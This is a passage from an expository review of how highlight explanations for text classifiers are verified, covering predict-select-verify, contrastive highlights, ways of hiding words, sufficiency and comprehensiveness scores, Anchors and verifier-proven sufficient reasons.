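Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that encoding and the dominant selector are impossible under this chain, because the predictor decides before the selector does anything. They are right about the decision, but the selector still sends the predictor a mask in step 3, and the predictor still has to output a particular answer. If the predictor had learned that marks near the start of a text mean "negative", the selector could pass the check for a negative answer by marking any words near the start.

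Training the predictor on random highlights, as REAL-X does, guards against this. A developer who trained it on the selector's own highlights would lose that protection while still following the three steps. A highlight made up of commas could also pass if the predictor really does associate commas with bad reviews, but then the highlight would accurately reflect how the predictor reacts to commas.

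Predicting first leaves more of the dominant selector problem unsolved. In the invented review from the previous section, the decision rested on "Iran", but the highlight showed "disappointed". Suppose a full-text predictor makes the same mistake for the same reason. The selector can still propose "disappointed", and the predictor can still output "negative" when it receives only that word, so the highlight passes verification. Claims 1 to 3 may all be true of the highlight, but the decision would still rest on "Iran", and the highlight would mislead the developer as before.

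Predict-select-verify improves on the old chain here because the selector no longer trains the predictor to treat "disappointed" as decisive. If the word passes, it is because of what the predictor learned from ordinary and randomly blanked reviews. But the developer mistakenly assumed that the highlight contained the grounds for the decision, and the new chain doesn't guarantee that. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the highlight need not include all the evidence the predictor considered, and that it did not cause the decision. The marked words were part of the full text, so they may have contributed to the decision, but passing the check doesn't show that they did.

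The third problem was lost accuracy. Here the system's decision is the full-text decision, so adding highlights doesn't lower accuracy, and a hospital could explain the model it actually uses. Any loss comes from preparing the predictor for blanked texts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained classifiers in a similar way, pairing each training text with a copy that had most of its words hidden. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, far less than most of the losses from select-predict.

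### Too many highlights pass

As it stands, the condition m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ is very easy to meet. If the selector marks every word, then h ⊙ x is just x, so the predictor receives the same text again and repeats its decision. A selector that always did this would satisfy the chain, but its highlights would give the reader no information.

Many smaller highlights pass too. Suppose a classifier outputs "negative" whenever it receives "horrendous" or "waste", and a ten-word review contains both words. Of the 1,024 possible highlights, 768 include at least one of the two, so three quarters would pass. Most of these also include irrelevant words.

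Limiting the size of highlights would not rule out trivial ones, because short highlights can be trivial in another way. Almost any sentiment classifier would predict "positive" from the word "nice" alone, taken from the long, mixed review of the book holder. Jacovi and Goldberg concede in a footnote that this highlight would probably not be useful evidence under their new chain either. It would pass whether the decision rested on the product's sturdiness, its price or the word "nice" itself, so passing doesn't help a reader tell which of these explains the decision.

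Searching for the shortest possible highlight can produce nonsense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a similar method before the term "predict-select-verify" existed. They repeatedly deleted the words that seemed to matter least, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. On three tasks, only about two words remained on average. One reading-comprehension question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", yet the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question, so "did" was sufficient only when combined with the full passage.

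People's reading comprehension score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they received the shortened questions. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between shortened inputs and versions with words deleted at random, and people chose each about equally often.

Jacovi and Goldberg count this experiment as a success for their approach because it exposed a fault in the models. That seems fair for debugging, but "did" doesn't explain why the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments". Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models to be uncertain about such remnants. The shortened reading-comprehension questions then kept 5.0 words on average instead of 2.3, and accuracy hardly changed. The improvement came from changing the predictor, which suggests that no rule about length would have been enough.

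A pass is also weaker evidence when the selector searches for a highlight that passes. Suppose a random two-word highlight from some review has a 10% chance of passing. If the chances are independent, a selector that tries 50 of them has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that passes, so finding one is weak evidence. The reader needs to know how often random highlights of the same length pass.

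Hase and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. They treated the choice of highlight as a search problem: among all highlights of a given size, find the one that loses the least confidence in the original decision,

loss = (confidence in ŷ on the full text) − (confidence in ŷ on the highlighted text).

They set the highlight size at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They gave each method the same computing budget and compared it with a search that tried random highlights and kept the best. Only a local search that they designed consistently beat random search. Well-known attribution methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients did not. So a highlight can do well on sufficiency just because the selector tried many random highlights and kept the best one.

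The chain therefore needs a limit on size and a stated rule for choosing among the highlights that pass. Several equally short highlights may pass without sharing any words. If the rule is "pick the one that looks most sensible", the selector will choose "disappointed" over "Iran" every time, and that choice will pass the check. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues, about select-predict systems, that accepting a highlight without understanding why the selector picked it is not really different from accepting the bare prediction. Predict-select-verify has the same weakness if its selector is another opaque model. With a rule such as "the shortest highlight that passes", the reader at least knows what the choice means.

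Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, use an explicit rule to choose which words to highlight. Their classifier compares a text with typical examples it has learned. After it decides, they remove up to ten words one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduces the similarity to the examples behind the decision. They then highlight the smallest group of removed words that accounts for at least 75% of the total reduction. On film reviews, confidence in the decision fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points when the classifier was given only the highlighted words, and by 52.9 points when those words were removed.

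The second figure bears on claim 1 within the full text, because removing the words weakened the decision. It doesn't justify the paper's further conclusion that the highlights show everything the model relied on, since removing other words might also weaken the decision. The first figure is an average, but the chain requires every highlight to pass. If one highlight in twenty lost 52 points, enough to change many decisions, and the others lost nothing, the average would still be 2.6.

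### Why this answer and not that one

Jacovi and Goldberg's own rule for choosing a meaningful highlight comes from research on how people explain things. When people ask "why P?", they usually mean "why P rather than Q?" Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the foil is that he drank nothing. If the foil is that he drank tea, thirst doesn't explain why he chose water, and "because he hates tea" would be a better answer.

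For a classifier, the fact is its decision and the foil is another class. The person asking picks a foil and marks a highlight h that they think supports it. Then the predictor runs on h alone.

If the predictor does not output the foil, the procedure ends there. The person has learned that the predictor disagrees about what h shows. If it does output the foil, the system looks for the smallest highlight h_c that contains all of h plus at least one more word and brings back the original decision:

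h_c = the smallest h + h_Δ with m_p((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = m_p(x),

where h_Δ stands for the added words. A solution always exists, because adding every remaining word gives back the full text and with it the original decision.

In the paper's step-by-step version of this procedure, the user searches for h_c when the predictor does *not* output the foil on h. This is a slip that contradicts the definition. The definition must be the intended version, because it agrees with the paper's automatic procedure and because the predictor outputs the foil on h in every printed example.

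Contrast makes some trivial highlights informative. Suppose a reader thinks the book-holder review should count as negative because the reviewer calls the product "a little too expensive for just a piece of plastic". They mark that sentence, and the predictor outputs "negative" for it. If adding "nice" is enough to restore "positive", the reader learns that one mild word outweighs a complaint about the price, which highlighting "nice" alone would not have shown.

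It also partly fixes the problem with claim 1. The predictor gives different answers on two blanked texts that differ only in h_Δ. A default response can't explain both answers, so the added words in h_Δ must have made the difference, at least when h is visible and everything else is hidden. But h itself may have contributed nothing if the foil is the predictor's default.

### The Siemens example

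Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate the method on the four-topic AG News dataset, using a version of BERT trained for the task. One article, headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", reports that a software flaw in the company's newest phones might reduce its handset division's earnings. The correct topic is Business, but the model chose Sci/Tech. The question is why the model preferred Sci/Tech to Business, which is the foil.

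Here, the automatic procedure set h to the longest highlight for which the model outputs the foil. That highlight was the body of the article without its headline.

| Text the model receives | Decision |
|---|---|
| Headline and body | Sci/Tech |
| Body only | Business |
| Body and "Siemens" from the headline | Sci/Tech |
| Body and "Cell" from the headline | Sci/Tech |
| Body and "Users" from the headline | Sci/Tech |

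The model would have been right without the headline, and any one of three headline fragments is enough to make it wrong. A plain highlight for Sci/Tech, such as "software flaw", would have passed the check without revealing this.

However, the mere presence of "Siemens" doesn't explain why the decision flipped, because the body begins with that word and the model had already received it when it chose Business. The model may give more weight to words in the headline or to repetition, or it may react to having fewer blanks at the start. A simple test would be to put a neutral word such as "Friday" in the same position.

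The rule for choosing h also has a flaw. If h is the longest of all the highlights that produce Business, then adding any hidden word must move the decision away from Business, because otherwise the longer highlight would have been chosen instead. With four topics, a change to Sci/Tech rather than, say, World is still informative. With only two classes, every hidden word would restore the original decision, and h_Δ could be any of them. The three fragments stand out from the other hidden words only if the search for h covered a narrower set of highlights, such as unbroken passages. A person who picks h for their own reasons avoids the problem.

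Finding the shortest extension also takes some effort. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest brute force, but a 40-word article has about 1.1 trillion possible masks. Requiring the highlight to be one unbroken passage leaves only 820, which makes the search quick, but the highlight then can't mark a word in the headline together with a phrase at the end.

The paper's examples are thin evidence that the method works. There are nine, drawn from four articles, with four from the Siemens article and three from a story about falling poverty. Jacovi and Goldberg deliberately chose articles that the model had misclassified, and in the manual examples they picked the user's highlight themselves. They don't report how often the procedure gives an intelligible answer, and they didn't test whether it helps people understand a model better. They say that their aim was a framework with proven guarantees and that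 the examples only illustrate it, so the case for the method depends more on what those guarantees cover.

Later work on contrast has taken other approaches. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) also asks why a classifier chose one label over another, such as dentist over accountant, or dentist over surgeon. It looks for the answer in the model's internal representation of the text and does not extend a highlight supplied by the user. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) finds no difference between model explanations with and without a foil, either for professions or for a task with only two classes. The two-class result is unsurprising, because whatever favors one class also counts against the other. The result for professions challenges contrastive methods more, since the classifier had several to choose from. People who had a foil in mind did seem to mark fewer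 words, which fits the idea that a contrast narrows the question.

### Disputes, debugging and advice

Jacovi and Goldberg apply contrastive highlights to the three uses they started from. In a dispute, the film's distributor thinks the review should count as positive and marks the sentence that shows it. If the model does not output "positive" for that sentence alone, the distributor can object that the model misread it. (The paper compares the model's output with the original decision here, but the argument only works if the output is compared with the foil, "positive".) If the model does output "positive", Jacovi and Goldberg say the distributor has no case, because the model provably treated the sentence as evidence for "positive" but other words outweighed it.

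Both halves of this can go wrong. In the toy classifier above, the distributor might mark "the acting is fine". The classifier outputs "negative" for those words, so the distributor objects that it misread the praise. In fact, it counted the praise as worth half a point, which was too little to overcome its default. The other half could fail with a classifier that outputs "negative" as soon as it finds the word "horrendous" and processes the rest only if it doesn't. This classifier outputs "positive" for "the acting is superb" alone, but in a review that also contained "horrendous", it would have ignored the acting, and the distributor's complaint would be correct. The procedure shows how the model treats a sentence on its own. To learn whether the sentence affected the actual decision, the distributor would need to change or remove it in the full review. Even if the decision stayed the same,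 the model's confidence might have changed.

Debugging is a better fit. A developer who knows that Siemens belongs under Business wants to find something that pushes the model toward the wrong label, and h_Δ does that. It doesn't need to be the only cause. But a repair aimed at one fragment may not correct the prediction, because "Cell" and "Users" would each still be enough to switch the prediction for the body of the article back to Sci/Tech, so the developer has to run the procedure again after each repair.

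The procedure is harder for someone who wants advice, because it begins with a highlight for the foil, and a person who doesn't know the answer may not know what to mark. They can use the automatic version instead, though the problem with the longest highlight remains. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that such a user can also gain or lose trust by checking whether h and h_Δ match their expectations. This is safer than judging an ordinary highlight by how convincing it looks, provided that the system chose h_Δ because it was the smallest addition that worked. If several additions tie and the system shows the most sensible one, the user is again trusting the model because its highlights are convincing.

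## What the model sees when the rest is hidden

To verify a highlight, the system removes or replaces the unmarked words and runs the predictor on the resulting artificial text. The prediction depends on the gaps or replacements as well as the highlight, so whether a highlight passes depends partly on how the system hides the other words.

### Ways of hiding words

The sixteen-word film review from the first section calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and ends with "I'm not going to waste any more words on it". If a selector highlights only "not" and "waste", there are four common ways to hide the other fourteen words.

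| Way of hiding | What the predictor receives | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The two-word text "not waste" | Same decision for this shorter text |
| Mask token | Both words in their original positions, with a placeholder for each of the others | Same decision when the other words are unknown |
| Zero vector | Both words, with a row of zeros for each of the others | Same decision when the other words add no content of their own |
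| Sampled replacement | Many complete texts that contain both words, with the others filled in by a second model | Same decision on average over texts the second model finds likely |

Deleting words can create new phrases. Here it puts "not" next to "waste", and "not waste" sounds like faint praise, which the review never contained. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) hid words by deleting them.

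Replacing each hidden word with a mask token keeps the remaining words apart, but it also reveals how many are missing. BERT learned to handle mask tokens from texts with about 15% of the words missing, whereas the highlight above hides almost 90%. Some models have no mask token. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) used the end-of-text token instead when testing GPT-2. GPT-2 has learned to treat that token as a boundary between documents, so a row of them doesn't simply mean "unknown word".

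A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and one way to hide a word is to set them all to 0, which gives the zero vector. No real word has that representation, so zero is not necessarily neutral. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test attribution scores for a model's uncertainty on medical exam questions. Zeroing the top-scoring words changed the uncertainty more than zeroing random words did. To compute the scores, the paper compared each question with other exam questions, cut or padded to the same length. It showed that cutting or padding can change the difference being explained, even when the scores add up correctly.

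Sampled replacements look the most natural. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes ReAGent, a method that uses the language model RoBERTa to generate them. But a model that generates good replacements will restore the information the test was supposed to hide. If someone removes "horrendous", RoBERTa can infer from "not going to waste any more words" that the missing adjective is probably harsh. The classifier then receives "terrible" and still predicts "negative", even if its original prediction relied entirely on "horrendous". Averaging over likely replacements also doesn't show how the classifier responds to unlikely ones, which would require checking every allowed replacement.

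How the predictor processes the altered text also matters. In the models that Huang and Chan study, a mechanism called attention determines how much each word's representation draws on the others. They test the models both with attention recomputed for the altered text and with attention fixed as it was for the original. Recomputing attention shows what the remaining words could do in a new context, while fixing it comes closer to showing what they contributed in the original one.

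### Scores for keeping and removing words

Verification gives a yes or no. DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores that measure the change in confidence instead. Let p(x) be the probability that the predictor gives its original decision on the full text, p(h) the probability it gives that same decision on the highlight alone, and p(x∖h) the probability on the text without the highlight. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(h)

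comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖h)

A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that little confidence was lost when the other words disappeared. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the decision suffered without the highlight. (Some later papers flip the first score so that high is good for both.)

Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that the review above is negative. It is 90% confident when given only "extraordinarily horrendous" and 70% confident when given everything else. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Comprehensiveness is modest because the refusal to waste words also suggests a bad review. "Horrendous" could still have contributed a lot to the original decision, since either phrase can support a negative prediction without the other.

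The sufficiency score and the verification result can disagree. With two classes, a highlight that lowers confidence from 95% to 51% passes verification with a sufficiency score of 0.44, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% fails with a score of 0.02.

For attribution scores, someone still has to choose how many top words count as the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They called the average the area over the perturbation curve, because it resembles the area between the model's original confidence and the curve of its confidence as words are removed.

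#### Comparing models

Researchers have used these averages to argue that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that did this, and they used two tiny models to show why it is unsafe. Each model computes a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1, so its weights are perfect attribution scores. In this version of the measure, the tester removes inputs one at a time until none are left and averages the drop in output over the four steps. Removing the most important inputs first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the least important first gives sufficiency.

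| Weights | Drops, most important first | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The attributions are exactly right for both models, but the second model scores better on both measures only because it relies more heavily on one input.

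The comprehensiveness scores a model allows also depend on how its inputs interact. Edin and colleagues built one model that needs only one input from each pair and another that needs both. The best possible ordering of inputs scores 0.6 on the first model, while the worst scores 0.65 on the second. Real models differed just as much. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit averaged around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first classifier and poor for the second.

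Their repair is to find the lowest and highest scores possible for each model and text, and rescale:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both models in the table then get a perfect comprehensiveness score of 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and ten words can be removed in 3.6 million orders. An approximate search took about a minute for a hundred-word text with BERT, though models trained on AG News needed a search 200 times as wide. Normalising often changed which model scored as more faithful, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within one model. Older comparisons between methods on a single model are therefore safer than those between models. However, normalising doesn't make the altered texts more natural, because the limits come from running the model on the same kind of altered text.

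#### Hiding words partially

Another complaint is that these scores don't account for how much importance an attribution method assigns to each word. If two methods both rank "like" and "movie" as the top two words, removing those words gives both methods the same score, even if they differ on which word matters more. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore hid words partially. For their sufficiency score, a word with an attribution score of 0.8 keeps each number in its representation with probability 0.8, and the rest become 0. For comprehensiveness, the probability is 0.2.

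The scores were tested by pairing a real attribution with a random one for the same text and counting how often the real one scored better. Partial hiding raised this rate from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency.

Those rates are low, given that the real attributions were compared with random numbers. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because both scores treat a rise in confidence as no change, and a tie doesn't count as a preference for the real attribution. The attribution methods may also have been poor, which would have left little for a good score to detect. Either way, the result gives little reason to trust a score for a single text.

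Huang and Chan later found a flaw in a version of these scores for models that generate text. A word's attribution score sets its chance of being kept, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and may look more sufficient for that reason alone. Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, if the target share is 0.5, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 can be squared to give 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.5 and keep the same order. In their tests on Llama and Mistral models, no attribution method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency score.

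### Confident answers to fragments

All of these scores assume that the predictor's confidence on an altered text is meaningful. The experiment that shortened a question to "did" gives a reason to doubt this, because the model grew more confident. Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021), they still made confident predictions when 95% of the pixels in small photographs were hidden, though people could recognise nothing in the pixels that remained.

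One of two explanations for such results is that the fragment contains real information that people don't notice. Carter and colleagues found evidence for this when classifiers trained only on such fragments reached high accuracy on new fragments. The pixels helped predict the label within that dataset, though they were useless outside it. A highlight made of those pixels could therefore be accurate about the model even though it would look absurd.

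The other explanation is that the model has no basis for its answer. Training on complete reviews prepares the model to classify complete reviews, but leaves its answers for two words and a row of placeholders largely to chance. In the paper discussed in the previous section, Hase and colleagues argued that such answers depend on the random numbers a model starts training with. Two copies of a classifier trained from different random numbers could agree on every ordinary review and disagree about "horrendous" surrounded by blanks. The highlight would pass for one copy and fail for the other, which would reveal little about how either one handles reviews. Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words and found that some produced more unfamiliar texts than others. They recommended using mask tokens where the model has them, and Edin and colleagues did so.

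A developer can exploit this gap. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a method that detects whether a text is complete or has missing words and adjusts the model's confidence accordingly. On a set of biomedical articles, this raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, although the highlights were still random and the model's accuracy score on complete articles stayed at 58.2. A good score is therefore weak evidence if the model's developer wanted one.

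Carton and colleagues tried to determine whether models lose accuracy on highlights because information is missing or because the format is unfamiliar, so they trained a new model only on human highlights. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a model trained on full texts lost accuracy when given only the highlights. The model trained on highlights did significantly better, which suggests that some of the loss came from the unfamiliar format rather than missing information.

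But the retrained model may also have learned a code like those select-predict systems can develop. DeYoung and colleagues explain that annotators could mark words only in the second sentence when the answer was "neutral", and had to mark at least one word in each sentence when it was "contradiction". A model trained on these highlights could therefore learn a good deal about the answer from which sentence was blank. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the highlight for a neutral pair about a man in white shorts keeps only "man" and "running on the sidewalk" from the second sentence. Those words can't show that the first sentence leaves the matter open, but the blank first sentence strongly suggests that the answer is neutral.

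### Blank and random highlights

A tester can check, without retraining anything, whether other highlights would have passed just as easily. Carton and colleagues report a case in which even an empty highlight would have. Their classifier detects personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. It correctly classified the comment "makes sense. have a good one" as containing no attack. The human annotators had marked nothing in the comment, so their highlight was empty. It still scored 0.971 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect, because the classifier also predicts "no attack" when it receives no text.

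A hypothetical example shows the effect on a pass rate. Suppose a sentiment classifier answers "positive" when it receives blank text. It labels 500 reviews positive and 500 negative, and a selector chooses a two-word highlight for each. The tester runs the same check on two random words from each review and on blank text.

| Highlight | Pass rate, "positive" decisions | Pass rate, "negative" decisions | Pass rate, all decisions |
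|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the selector | 98% | 80% | 89% |
| Two random words | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Blank | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The tester should report pass rates for each class separately, because only the negative highlights have passed a test that they could easily have failed. The overall pass rate of 89% is well above both controls, but for positive decisions the selector does hardly better than random words and slightly worse than no words at all. A pass on a positive decision has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, against the hypothesis that the selector picked words at random. For a negative decision, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8.

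The random highlights need to match the chosen ones in more than length. If the selector always picks an unbroken phrase, the control should too. If the selector tries 50 candidates and keeps the best, the control should keep the best of 50 random ones.

DeYoung and colleagues included random orderings in their benchmark, and the results varied widely. The table shows sufficiency scores (lower is better) for words ranked by attention, a common attribution method, and for words ranked at random.

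| Dataset | Ranked by attention | Ranked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | 0.583 | 0.487 |

Attention's score of 0.122 was no better than a random ordering's on that dataset, and on e-SNLI attention did worse than random. Without that comparison, 0.122 might have looked respectable.

Carton and colleagues built the blank control into the score. With p(0) as the confidence in the original decision when the predictor receives no text, their normalised sufficiency works out as

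(p(h) − p(0)) / (p(x) − p(0))

This score is the share of the confidence gained from the full text that the highlight recovers by itself, limited to between 0 and 1. If the classifier is 95% confident on the full review, 90% on the highlight and 60% on blank text, the highlight recovers 0.30 of a possible 0.35, or 86%. An empty highlight always recovers 0%. After this correction, the human highlights for "no attack" were barely more informative than empty ones.

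The formula doesn't work when the classifier is as confident on the blank text as on the full text, because there is no gain in confidence to attribute. This seems right. If the classifier labels text harmless unless it detects an insult, no phrase in "makes sense. have a good one" accounts for the decision. The explanation is that the classifier detected nothing to change its default label, which a highlight can show only by being empty.

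The blank control is also supposed to correct for unfamiliar inputs, but completely blank text is itself about as unfamiliar as an input can be. If p(0) is partly an accident of training, the normalised score is too.

### Training on partly hidden text

The obvious remedy is to train the model on partly hidden texts. Jacovi and Goldberg did this, as did Hase and colleagues. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) extended the idea in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models on a mixture of complete texts and texts with random words masked. On 16 datasets, they tested statistically whether masked texts still produced unusual internal activations in the model. They could then measure faithfulness directly by masking words and running the model again.

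This training gives the predictor's answers to fragments a definite meaning. If the predictor has been trained on many reviews with only a few words visible, its best answer to "horrendous" and a row of placeholders is an estimate of how often reviews with that word in that position are negative. Its answer then depends less on the random starting point of training.

The predictor still has a default, though. If 60% of the training reviews are positive, a well-trained predictor should be about 60% confident in "positive" when every word is hidden. It therefore still decides "positive" for blank text, and an empty highlight verifies every positive decision. The normalised score is easier to interpret because p(0) now reflects how common each label is, but the tester still needs the controls.

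Madsen and colleagues found that attribution methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful on their models. This may be a real advantage, because unfamiliar inputs also cause problems for those methods and the training helps them too. But the same result would appear if the test favoured methods that resemble it. Edin and colleagues mention this objection to all scores that remove words and measure the change. Such a score is itself a kind of attribution method, so it may partly measure how similar another method is to it.

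The more serious objection is that the training produces a different model, and may change what the highlight is supposed to explain. Suppose every review that contains "horrendous" also contains "waste". An ordinary classifier can learn to rely on "waste" and ignore "horrendous", since "horrendous" adds nothing. Once training hides words at random, "waste" is sometimes missing, so the classifier has to learn to use "horrendous" as well. A highlight of "horrendous" would then pass the test on the new classifier and could be quite accurate about it, but it would be false of the old one.

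How much this matters depends on which model people use. If a hospital deploys a model it trained on partly hidden texts, the highlights describe the model in use, and the only drawback is any loss of accuracy, which Hase and colleagues found to be small. This training may even help, since Carter and colleagues reported that hiding parts of the input during training made image classifiers less likely to give confident answers based on meaningless fragments.

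If the hospital already has a model and can't replace it, a retrained copy is a poor substitute, because similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar decisions. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different patients. The hospital could measure how often the two models agree and use the copy's highlights only when they do, but models can reach the same decision from different words, as with "horrendous" and "waste".

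## Requiring the decision to hold for every version of the hidden text

Suppose a toy classifier outputs "positive" if a review contains "good" and doesn't contain "not", and "negative" otherwise. It labels the ten-word review "A good film with a clever plot and strong acting" positive. If a selector highlights "good" and blanks out the other nine words, the classifier still outputs "positive", so the highlight passes a test that only blanks out the hidden words. It fails if the decision must hold for every version of the hidden text, because one of the hidden words could be "not", which would change the output to "negative".

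Blanking shows that "good" is enough when the review contains nothing else. A reader who sees the highlight may well wrongly assume that "good" is enough whatever else the review contains.

### Three strengths of sufficiency

Let z be a replacement text of the same length as x, and let (x_h, z) be the text that keeps the words marked by h and takes all the others from z. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three conditions that a highlight might have to meet:

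- **One fixed replacement.** m_p(x_h, z) = m_p(x) for a single chosen z, such as a row of mask tokens.
- **Most sampled replacements.** When z comes at random from a stated distribution, m_p(x_h, z) = m_p(x) with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, up to 5% of replacements may change the decision.
- **Every replacement in a stated range.** m_p(x_h, z) = m_p(x) for all z in the range. A highlight that meets this condition is a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation.

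The table applies these conditions to the highlight "good" in the ten-word review.

| What replaces the other nine words | Replacements that keep "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | The only one tried | Passes |
| Random words, each with a 0.5% chance of being "not" | 0.995⁹ = 95.6% | Passes at a 95% threshold |
| Random words, each with a 1% chance of being "not" | 0.99⁹ = 91.4% | Fails at a 95% threshold |
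| Any words at all | Not all | Fails |

In the last row, the only sufficient reason is the whole review, because "not" could appear in any unmarked position. Words like "with" are highlighted only because marking them keeps "not" out of their positions. But for the review "This film is not good", "not" is a sufficient reason by itself. A decision that depends on a word being absent therefore needs a much larger highlight than one that depends on a word being present.

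A highlight might still fail for blanks even if it passes for every replacement in a range that excludes them, or for most random replacements. Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested very short highlights of IMDB film reviews, produced by a method called Anchors. With random words in the other positions, 89.1% of the highlights preserved the decision, but with mask tokens only 39.6% did. The classifier had not been trained on reviews made up almost entirely of mask tokens, which may explain the gap.

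### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method for finding highlights that keep the model's decision the same for most sampled replacements of the hidden text. An anchor is a rule that certain words must be present. Its precision is how often the model makes the original decision on sampled texts containing those words, and its coverage is the share of all sampled texts that contain them. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

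The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. Since precision can only be estimated from samples, the search keeps sampling until a rule meets the threshold with 95% confidence. For "This movie is not bad", which a sentiment classifier labelled positive, the anchor consisted of the words "not" and "bad".

Anchors can reveal odd behaviour. A system that answers questions about pictures was asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" and correctly answered "dog". The anchor was just "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked about the floor.

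Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. For one picture, 93.0% of their predictions were right after they saw one anchor, compared with 57.5% after one explanation from LIME, which gives attribution scores. They made predictions for 31.9% of cases with the anchor and 71.5% with the LIME explanation. But on a dataset about income, two LIME explanations did slightly better than two anchors.

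A precision of 0.95 means little without the sampling distribution. The original method replaces a word with a similar word of the same part of speech, so it would probably never replace "film" or "with" with "not". The highlight "good" would then have a precision close to 100% in the ten-word review, even though the classifier is very sensitive to "not". *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the method's default software samples replacements differently from the original paper and looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage.

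As with the blank control, the precision of the empty rule, which marks no words, is worth reporting. It may reach 0.95 if the classifier nearly always outputs "positive".

Anchors are least helpful for borderline decisions. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' models was 57% confident that a man earned more than $50,000 a year. The anchor had to include nine of the twelve facts about him, so it applied to hardly anyone else and showed little more than that the decision was close.

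### Proving that no replacement changes the decision

Sampling can miss a rare replacement that changes the decision. To rule one out, researchers use a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range produces a different decision.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three inputs, whose values are 0, 1 and 1. The network chooses class 2 over class 1 by 46 to 15. To test a highlight of the second and third inputs, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. It then computes the range of each later value in the network. For example, one internal unit adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value must be between 3 and 5. The final score is between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so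 the two highlighted inputs are a sufficient reason.

To find a smaller sufficient reason, a simple deletion algorithm runs the verifier repeatedly:

1. Mark every part of the input.
2. Unmark one part, and use the verifier to find out whether any values of the unmarked parts would change the decision.
3. If none would, leave the part unmarked. Otherwise, mark it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every part has had one turn.

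Trying to unmark each part once is enough. If unmarking a part allows the decision to change, unmarking other parts as well can't prevent that change, because the same replacement is still available. This doesn't hold for checks that use a single fixed replacement, where hiding one word might change the decision and also hiding another might change it back.

The result is subset-minimal, which means that unmarking any one of the marked parts would allow the decision to change. It may still be much larger than the smallest sufficient reason, and it may contain unnecessary parts if the verifier uses approximate ranges. Approximate ranges can overlap even when the true ranges don't, and the algorithm then has to keep the part marked unless it can settle the question another way.

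This guarantee is stronger than the one Anchors gives because it allows no exceptions within the range. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared the two approaches on models built from decision trees. Sufficient reasons from a tool called PyXAI almost always had a precision of 1, while the anchors' precision stayed above their 0.95 threshold.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest one

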